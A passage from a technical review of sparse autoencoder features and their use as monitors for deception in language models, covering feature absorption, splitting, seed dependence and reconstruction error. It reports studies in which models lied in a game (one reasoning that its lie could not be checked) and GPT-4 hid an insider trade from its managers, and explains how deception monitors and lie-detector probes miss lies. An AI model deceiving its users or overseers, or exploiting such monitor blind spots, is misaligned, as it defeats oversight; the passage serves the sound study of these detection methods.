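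A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. They consider $k$ specific concepts active at once, whose individual content has a scale of $\alpha$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, using only the shared feature becomes cheaper than using only the $k$ specific ones above

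$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

At this value, the penalty for $k$ features, $k\lambda$, equals the penalty for one feature plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two concepts and about 0.28 with ten. On synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. If fraud, flattery and bluffing merged into one feature in this way, "deception" might be an accurate label for it, but a monitor couldn't tell from that feature whether the model was defrauding someone or bluffing at poker.

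### Different dictionaries, different features

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. They detected splits by testing whether one more feature raised a probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because a researcher can still find the narrower features.

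Splitting is more of a problem when the network uses the broad concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature splitting into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. A large dictionary could likewise have features for fraud, flattery and bluffing but none for deception. Someone who searched it for "deception" might wrongly conclude that the network lacks the concept.

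Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, dispute some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). They tested completeness by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. For GPT-2, the dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. Some added features lowered the reconstruction error, which meant they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others raised the error because the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now counting it twice. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the features were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

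Features from large dictionaries were often not atomic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the features' directions, and it broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Sparsity encourages such combinations because they reduce the number of active features. A dictionary with separate features for three colors and three shapes needs two active features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. A "scheming AI" feature could arise similarly. A smaller dictionary for the same network might have separate "AI" and "scheming" features, in which case the more alarming label would be a product of the dictionary's size.

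Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data and changed only the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

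A feature can have a label that scores well and still have no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

SAEs trained with the penalty from the first section overlapped more than those that keep the $K$ largest values, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Longer training also raised the overlap. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences, because overlap fell when they let more features fire, which usually makes absorption less common. Two dictionaries can also divide the same information into different features, so if only 30% of features match one to one, the other 70% don't necessarily carry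 different information. But a claim about a particular "deception" feature would be stronger if a second SAE, trained with another seed, had a feature that fired on the same passages.

The choice of L0 can make an SAE's features wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated data with five directions, of which two were present on average. They started an SAE with the correct features, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from them. The SAE mixed some of one direction into the feature for another if the two often occurred together, and a negative amount if they seldom did.

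A larger simulation had a true L0 of 11, but the SAE was restricted to an L0 of 5. It learned the wrong features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features at the same L0. A lower reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has the right features.

SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. There may be no single right L0, though. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter features for Gemma were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the best value varied by letter.

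If stories about lying are often also about crime, a "deception" feature from a dictionary whose L0 is too low might include some of the direction for crime. Steering with it could then make a model sound criminal as well as dishonest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this kind of mixing helps explain why steering with SAE features often works less well than hoped.

### A hypothetical lie about a trade

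Suppose a brokerage uses a language model to write client reports and monitors a feature labeled "deception". The dictionary also has a feature that fires when someone hides the real reason for a trade. Its strongest examples are all about shares and brokers, so the describer labels it "trading".

Hiding the reason for a trade is a form of deception, so this feature can absorb the deception direction, and the "deception" feature then doesn't fire on such passages. If a feature that fired on all trading absorbed that direction, it would add deception to honest trades too, so the absorbing feature has to be narrower than its label.

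Before installing the monitor, researchers tested the "deception" feature on 1,000 lies, only 50 of which were about trades. It fired on 900 of the other 950 and on none of the 50, so they reported a sensitivity of 90%. At the brokerage, however, every lie is about a trade. Suppose that 5% of the reports contain such a lie and that the feature never fires on an honest report. If the feature is silent, someone who relies on the 90% figure will estimate the chance of a lie as

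$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%$$

The real chance is still 5%, because the feature doesn't activate on any report. The monitor may show "trading" on the dishonest ones, but nobody will find that suspicious in a report about trades.

The same dictionary can lead to the opposite error. Suppose other researchers use contrastive selection to find a deception feature, and most of their deceptive transcripts involve hidden reasons for trades. They will probably pick the narrow feature, because it separates their two sets well, and label it "strategic deception". When it fires on a client report, they may conclude that the model has a general motive to deceive. But the feature represents only one kind of concealment, so it gives them no evidence about how the model behaves on other subjects.

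Steering could seem to confirm their label. The narrow feature's direction includes the deception direction it absorbed, so strengthening the feature might make the model lie about the weather too. But turning down the general "deception" feature might leave the lies about trades untouched. Similarly, when Chanin and colleagues edited the letter features to change which first letter Gemma reported, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

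Testing the features on lies about many subjects, and reporting the results for each subject separately, would reveal both errors. With a large set of labeled lies, researchers could also train a probe for deception and look for passages where the probe detects a lie but the "deception" feature does not activate. The features that contribute most to the probe's direction on those passages may have absorbed the "deception" feature. Absorption is one possible reason a deception feature fails to activate during a lie, as features in Llama 3.3 70B did in tests that the next section describes.

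### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption. The remedy with the clearest measured benefit is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its features and requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. In their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they used the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of these nested dictionaries:

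$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (The full loss has another term, which helps to revive features that never fire.)

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the one for "short". On "short", the activation is $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$. The small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the S feature fires, because only $\mathbf{s}$ is missing from the reconstruction, and 2 if it doesn't, because both directions are missing. Absorption reduces the full dictionary's sparsity penalty by about $0.59\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, that is 0.23, much less than the 1 it adds to the small dictionary's error.

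Bussmann and colleagues saw the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-words feature that also fired on "Lily".

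On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK, a standard type that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens. The results at an L0 of 40 were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. The slightly worse reconstruction had little effect on the language model's predictions at larger L0s. The Matryoshka features did better in tests of removing a single concept. Their automated labels scored about the same as those for BatchTopK, despite the tenfold difference in absorption. The usual label scores therefore seem to be of little use for detecting such gaps in a feature.

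The benefit may be smaller for deception than for spelling. Nearly every word has a first letter, so a letter feature is very useful in the smallest dictionary. Deception is rarer, so its feature might end up in a later part of the dictionary, alongside the features that could absorb it. The nested loss would not prevent absorption in that case, because no smaller dictionary would contain the deception feature without them.

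Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by measuring how similar the features' decoder directions are to each other on average. In their simulations, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, and advise using it alongside probing tests. It also requires training SAEs at a range of L0s. In their simulation, starting training with too high an L0 and lowering it later fully repaired the features, but starting too low and raising it didn't.

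Other proposals change how the SAE assigns content to features. Jin, Wang and colleagues in *C$^{2}$R* blame splitting and absorption on training that optimizes each sample separately, and add a term that encourages consistency across samples. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. It measures partial absorption as well as cases where the main features do not activate at all.

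## "Deception" features in Llama 3.3 70B, tested on lies and on claims of experience

Two groups steered "deception" features in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using SAE tools from the interpretability company Goodfire. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, turned the features up and down and found that the model kept lying in a game. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, turned similar features down and found that the model claimed to be conscious far more often. They took this as a sign that its denials of consciousness might be dishonest.

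Both groups steered a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It is probably the same feature, since they used the same company's tools on the same model, but neither paper gives the feature's number. The shared label doesn't prove it, because a dictionary can contain several features with nearly identical labels. Ronge and colleagues found that five features in a single layer had labels mentioning coffee.

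### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. Their version has three Liberals, one Fascist and a Fascist Leader, who wins at once if the players elect him president. The prompt opens with "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", makes the model the Fascist Leader and supplies an invented transcript of the first five rounds. In the sixth round the model is a candidate for president, and two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist before it writes its speech. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders.

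The setup makes it fairly easy to tell a lie from a mistake, because the model's role is in the prompt. Some models also mentioned their role in their reasoning just before denying it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the system couldn't check its answer and that claiming to be a Liberal was the most effective strategy.

All 38 models lied at least once, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers ran each model only 2 to 30 times. A model that lies in one run out of five has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten runs. Grok 3, from xAI, lied in 2 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that most models had too few runs for statistical significance, and they lost some records when a hosting service closed. Still, they report that the most capable models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4,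 lied every time, and that Llama 3.3 70B was in a group that lied in 90% to 100% of runs. Models also lied when the factions were snails and slugs instead of political parties.

This reveals little about the models' own motives, because the prompt asks for a ruthless player in a game that involves bluffing. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their instruction rules out claims about spontaneous deception. The instruction also complicates the test of the features. The speech deceives only fictional players and does what the user asked, so a feature that tracked attempts to deceive the user should not activate.

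### Silent features and ineffective steering

To see whether any features respond to these lies, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched its automated labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were inactive in most of the deceptive speeches:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
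- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

These features also did not activate on selected transcripts from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid an insider trade from its managers. Only feature 5665, labeled as about secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The paper's conclusion extends the finding to Llama, but all the inactive features it names are from Gemma.

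The news feature unsurprisingly did not fire, since nothing in the game resembles a news report. The other three inactive features have labels that fit better, and "falsehoods in political speech" describes a candidate's false speech almost exactly. Those features may respond only to text about deception, which "I am a Liberal" is not. More specific features may also have absorbed these cases, as in the previous section, or the labels may simply be wrong. The feature that did fire is ambiguous too, because the whole game is about secret roles. Finding out what it tracks would require checking whether it is just as active when the model plays a Liberal and answers truthfully.

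For the steering tests, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and the game with snails and slugs. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about topics such as deception, scheming, identity and concealment. Goodfire's dashboard lets users set each feature to a value between −1 and +1. The model falsely claimed to be a Snail both when "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 and when it was set to +1. None of the deception features produced an honest answer when turned all the way down, although the wording of the lie sometimes changed.

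As a control, they turned down a feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas. This is good evidence that the dashboard works, but it tests a topic, whereas lying is a behaviour. A closer control would be to turn down the deception features and ask the model for an essay about con artists. If the model then avoided the subject, the features would represent deception as a topic, and their labels would be accurate in that limited sense.

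What the failures mean also depends on what a setting of −1 does. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe it as suppressing the feature completely, which would mean clamping it at zero. If the feature is already silent during the lie, that changes nothing. Berg and colleagues, who used the same company's tools, describe steering as adding a scaled version of the feature:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

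Here a negative $\alpha$ changes the activation even when the feature is off. It pushes the activation opposite to the feature's direction, to values it may never reach in normal use. The opposite of a "deception" direction does not necessarily represent honesty.

With more than 100 features to test, the researchers probably gave each one few runs, so a feature that halved the rate of lying could easily go unnoticed. If the model lies in the only run with a feature turned down, its true rate of lying in that condition could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Ten lies in ten runs would put the rate above about 74%, and 30 in 30 would put it above about 90%.

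An appendix lists three exceptions to the negative result. Turning three features down together as far as possible occasionally stopped the lying but also made the text much less coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth, which no other feature did.

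These exceptions fit the findings in the section on reasoning features, where features chosen for what activates them were often poor for steering. The feature that made the model confess is about articles and linking words, so nobody would have chosen it for that purpose, and the feature that induced lying has a label about the victims of lies. Steering with three features together stopped the lying but seemed to break the model. DeLeeuw and colleagues concede that deception may be so closely tied to the model's ability to play the game that one can't remove it without damaging the rest. If so, the steering may have partly succeeded.

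### Trading features read as ethical decisions

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues set the labels aside and compared the activity of many features at once. They wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario and sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups. The model either made the trade ("engagement"), found the trade but didn't make it, or did something else, which counted as refusal. They then ranked features by how much their average activation differed between engagement and refusal:

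$$|\bar{a}_i^{\text{engagement}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{refusal}}|$$

The researchers plotted the features' activity in two dimensions, using one SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and another for a 70-billion-parameter one, and the two groups formed separate clusters. For the SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model, which had labels, they list four of the features that differed most. The labels describe these as features for code that executes trades, fields that hold a quantity, financial transactions and the regulation of securities markets.

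DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the SAE captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns", but the format of the responses could explain the result more simply. A response that makes a trade has to contain an order, probably with a number of shares in a structured field, and a refusal doesn't. All four features could separate the groups for that reason, without representing anything about ethics. Contrastive selection has the same weakness here as in the search for reasoning features.

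In the original scenario, GPT-4 deceived its managers when it reported why it had traded, not when it made the trade. The groups here depend only on whether the model traded, so the experiment is at best a test for insider trading. The clusters also don't measure how well the features would classify new prompts. The paper reads ethical decisions into feature labels about order forms, which is odd given its skepticism about labels that mention deception.

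### Steering and claims of experience

Berg and colleagues tested when language models claim to have experiences. They told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. They ran each model 50 times. The three control conditions were writing about the history of Rome, generating ideas about consciousness, and no preliminary task. Six of the seven models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of runs after the self-referential prompt, and in at most 2% of runs in each control condition. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, often reported an experience without the self-referential prompt too.

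One explanation is that the models were playing along with the prompt. To test this, Berg and colleagues used six SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B connected with deception or roleplay. Their labels include "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly. They set each feature to values from −0.6 to +0.6, the range in which they say Goodfire's features are most stable, and averaged the answers over ten random seeds at each value.

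For each of the six, turning the feature down made the model say yes nearly every time, and turning it up made yes much rarer. In a further test, they picked two to four of the features at random and moved them together:

| Setting of the features | Runs | Claimed consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 50 | 96% |
| +0.4 to +0.6 | 50 | 16% |

The difference is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a serious explanation.

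Berg and colleagues also ran the steered model on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. The model answered 44% truthfully with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. It was more truthful with them turned down in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. They suggest that the features may belong to a general "honesty axis".

However, both TruthfulQA scores come from a steered model, and the analysis compares them only with each other. Without the unsteered model's score, we can't tell whether turning the features down made the answers more truthful or turning them up just made them less truthful. A false answer also isn't necessarily a lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, point out that benchmarks of this kind often conflate a lack of knowledge with deception. The language model that judged the answers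 for Berg and colleagues had to label each one truthful or deceptive, with no option for an honest mistake.

### Are the denials the pretence?

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of experience were roleplay, strengthening the roleplay and deception features should have produced more such claims. It produced fewer. They write that, taken at face value, this result implies the models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. They don't claim that current models are conscious, but they warn that training models not to report experiences could teach them to conceal their internal states.

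The inference depends on the labels. The experiment itself established that moving the model's activations along certain directions changes its answer from no to yes. To conclude that the noes are deceptive, one has to assume that those directions represent the model's own deception. Other meanings would fit the answers as well:

| What the features might represent | Why turning them up would produce denials | What follows about denials without steering |
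|---|---|---|
| The model's own deception | The model hides an experience | They may be dishonest |
| Pretence as a topic | The model describes its awareness as fake | Nothing |
| The trained assistant's manner | The model falls back on a standard disclaimer | They are a product of training, whether true or false |
| Negative answers | The model says no more often | Nothing |

Some answers that Berg and colleagues print suggest that the features represent pretence as a topic. With the features turned up, the model called itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". A model would naturally write this if it combined a question about consciousness with the idea of fakery. In another answer, which fits this reading less well, the model says that it denies awareness because of its training, but a model can write that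 without any access to what training did to it.

The negative-answer reading is worth testing because claiming consciousness always meant answering yes. Moustafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers for lies failed when statements changed from affirmative to negative. A simple bias toward yes should have led the model to endorse more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, so the results there count somewhat against it. Asking the opposite question, such as "Do you lack subjective experience right now?", would test the reading directly.

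Berg and colleagues discuss several rival explanations. One is that developers train models to deny being conscious, and that steering merely weakens this training. They reply that turning the features down should then also have made the model more willing to write violent, toxic, sexual, politically biased or self-harm content. In 20 runs for each kind of content, its scores stayed at or near the bottom of a five-point scale. This is a reasonable argument against a general loss of restraint, but developers may train models to deny consciousness separately from training them to refuse to write violent text. The features also weren't entirely specific to honesty, because turning them up raised the average toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05.

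The paper's other reply is that steering had no effect after the three control conditions. In 20 runs of each, the model never claimed an experience, whether the features were turned up or down. This makes it less likely that steering simply switches off the trained denial, but it also counts against the paper's own reading that these features make the model hide an experience. If they did, turning them down should also bring out the claim when someone just asks. With no claims in 20 runs, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 14%.

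Berg and colleagues could answer that the experience arises only during self-referential processing. The model's denials in ordinary conversation would then be true. But Berg and colleagues cite the uniform wording of the denials in the control conditions as a further sign of roleplay, and on this account those denials would be neither deceptive nor controlled by the six features.

Another possible explanation is that texts about self-reference often also discuss consciousness, so the prompt leads the model to write in that style. Berg and colleagues reply that generating ideas about consciousness did not lead to claims of experience. Their results for Claude 4 Opus weaken this reply. The model reported an experience in every run with no preliminary task but in only 22% of runs after generating ideas about consciousness, and they suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers its trained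 disclaimer. If that happens in other models too, generating these ideas would suppress claims of experience even if the association between self-reference and consciousness were real.

Berg and colleagues leave open the possibility that models imitate human first-person writing without representing this as roleplay. This may be the most serious rival explanation, because it explains why strengthening roleplay features doesn't increase claims of experience, and it doesn't require those claims to be true. The researchers also can't rule out that steering partly interferes with trained behaviour. They say that settling this will require models that haven't had such training, and that they have only behavioural evidence for the closed models.

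Two further measurements would help. One is how active the six features are when the unsteered model denies being conscious. If they are silent, the denials don't depend on them, and steering has only introduced something new. The other is the effect of unrelated features steered equally hard. Berg and colleagues varied the prompt and the subject matter, but without this comparison it remains possible that many other directions would have changed the answer too. (Steering can also have the reverse of the effect that a label suggests, as the section on Claude Mythos Preview describes.)

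### One feature in two experiments

If "tactical deception and misdirection methods" is the same feature in both studies, the results are hard to explain by saying that it controls honesty. A feature that controlled whether Llama says what it represents as true should have some effect on whether Llama lies about its role in a game, but DeLeeuw and colleagues found that it lied at both extremes of steering.

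Several explanations could reconcile the findings. The instruction to win at any cost may be too strong for one feature to overcome. A setting of −1 is outside the range that Berg and colleagues considered stable, and another deception feature had already made the model incoherent at +1 in the game. There may also have been too few runs to detect a moderate effect. Or the feature may influence how the model talks about itself without affecting whether it lies.

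Running the game 50 times with Berg and colleagues' groups of features at −0.6 to −0.4, and 50 times without steering, could distinguish these. One could also give Llama the self-referential prompt and ask questions with known answers, such as whether it has a human body. If turning the features down made the model say it has one, it would be unreasonable to treat its claim of consciousness as the more honest answer. If it still answered such questions correctly and also stopped lying in the game, the honesty reading would be much more plausible.

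### What many features reveal together

The failure of individual features doesn't mean that SAEs lose all information about lying, because many weak indicators can add up to a strong one. Suppose a feature's average activation is a fifth of a standard deviation higher on lies than on true answers ($d = 0.2$). If its values have a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random true answer is

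$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 56%, hardly better than guessing. But 100 independent features of this kind, added together, have $d = 0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$ and rank the pair correctly 92% of the time. Someone who watched any one of them would call it useless, and turning it down would probably not prevent a lie.

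Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector of this sort for Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one that contradicted information in the prompt. From a public set of SAEs, they took the 1,598 features whose written descriptions matched a list of keywords such as "deceit" and "lying". They computed each feature's highest, lowest and average value over an answer, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers. The detector had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the same method applied to the model's raw activations.

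The SAE detector therefore ranked about one pair in ten wrongly, compared with one in 140 for the raw activations. Cundy and Gleave expected the preselected features might have an advantage when labeled examples were scarce, but the raw activations still did much better with only 300 examples.

An AUROC of 0.903 is good evidence that the 1,598 features jointly carry information about whether an answer is false, but much weaker evidence that their descriptions are accurate. The keyword list also contains "Honest", "Trust", "Evidence" and "Valid", as well as "Forge" and "Fib", which would match "forget" and "fiber" if the search accepted the beginnings of longer words. The regression could give each feature any weight, so a feature described as "honest" could count toward classifying an answer as a lie. Testing whether the descriptions helped would require comparing these features with 1,598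 chosen at random.

The answers in this dataset, including the lies, also came from other models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the detector used Llama's activations while Llama processed them. In the terms of the first section, this is recognizing someone else's deception, which Llama could do well even if its own lies produced different activations.

Even the better detector partly relied on wording. When Cundy and Gleave wrote a false answer using words that were common in the truthful ones, such as "unfortunately", the detector put the probability of a lie at 0.07, compared with more than 0.999 for a plainly worded version of the same lie. It still detected the lie when they rewrote it as a poem or translated it into Russian, so it can't have depended on wording alone.

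Moustafa and colleagues used lies that open models had produced. They trained probes for Gemma 2 27B on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset, using either the raw activations of one layer or the roughly 131,000 features of an SAE for that layer, regardless of their labels. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. For comparison, they trained other probes on half of each test set, using the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The table gives the AUROC for the simplest probe, a logistic regression, and for these comparison probes.

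| What the model lied about | Raw activations | SAE features | Raw, trained on the same kind of lie | SAE, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

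The SAE features performed about as well as the raw activations, which is a better result for SAEs than Cundy and Gleave's. But on three of the four sets, neither kind of probe was much better than chance when trained on a different kind of lie. The comparison probes did clearly better, although the follow-up question may account for part of the difference. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance.

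An AUROC of 0.31, among the lowest scores, means that the probe usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A difference in tone could also explain the score. In most of the training examples that Cundy and Gleave print, the truthful answer admits to a problem and the lie is reassuring, although one lie exaggerates a danger instead. A probe that learned to associate caution with honesty would then give a low deception score to a cautious but false denial of knowing how to do something dangerous.

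Success on one kind of lie is therefore little evidence of success on others, and training on more varied lies doesn't seem to be enough to make a general detector. Using Mistral Small 24B, Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on one kind of lie (fabrications, omissions or exaggerations) with probes trained on a mixture of all three. The mixture wasn't the best choice on any of the four test sets.

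## The part of the activation that no feature explains

Even a probe trained on all of an SAE's features, like those Moustafa and colleagues trained, can use only the information in those features. The model's later layers receive the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, which has no label and does not appear in any list of active features. An explanation of a model's motives based on named features can therefore fit its behaviour but omit what caused it.

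### How much is missing

With the reconstruction error written as $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, any activation is an exact sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Researchers usually report the size of the error as explained variance, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

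Explained variance is based on squared lengths, which makes the error look smaller than it is. At 80% explained variance, the squared length of the error is 20% of the squared length of the centred activation $\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}$, so the error is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ times as long as the centred activation.

| Explained variance | Length of the error, relative to the centred activation (root mean square) |
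|---|---|
| 65% | 59% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% |

All three of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

Explained variance is also an average over all tokens, so rare content barely affects it. Suppose centred activations have a typical length of 10, and a direction for concealment has a strength of 3 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. Its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3^2 \approx 0.09$, out of a total of 100. An SAE could miss it and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of explained variance. SAEs also seem most likely to miss rare content. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test, and according to the survey, recovery was worse for features that seldom fired.

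A perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the features are right either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that when all activations lie along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct them without error. One construction uses a second direction $\mathbf{u}$, at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$, that never occurs in the data:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-}{2\cos\theta}$$

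At $\theta = 60°$, both features have a value of 1 and their $\mathbf{u}$ parts cancel. Switching one feature off creates a squared error of 1, the same as deleting the whole activation, and leaves a large $\mathbf{u}$ part in the activation. At 80°, the squared error is about 8.3. A researcher who removed one of these features and saw the output change could easily attribute the change to the concept named in the feature's label, when the cause was the leftover $\mathbf{u}$ part, which the model had never produced.

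### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

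An error might be linearly predictable because the dictionary lacks a direction. If an SAE has no feature for $\mathbf{v}$, its error always contains $(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$, which a linear map can compute exactly. Such an error may shrink as the dictionary grows and learns more features. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linear part did shrink, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active features. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

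The survey gives their fitted curve for the unexplained variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, as a function of the number of features $m$:

$$1 - \text{EV} = 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

| Features | Unexplained variance on the fitted curve | Relative length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 56% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 47% |
| No limit | 19% | 43% |

The last row extrapolates beyond any existing SAE. It also assumes about 60 active features per token, and allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear part. But it suggests that a larger dictionary alone won't explain the whole activation.

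The two parts of the error also differ in content. Engels and colleagues took one dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the suggestion that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a dictionary has not yet learned. A more powerful method of choosing feature values, applied to the same dictionary, barely reduced the nonlinear part.

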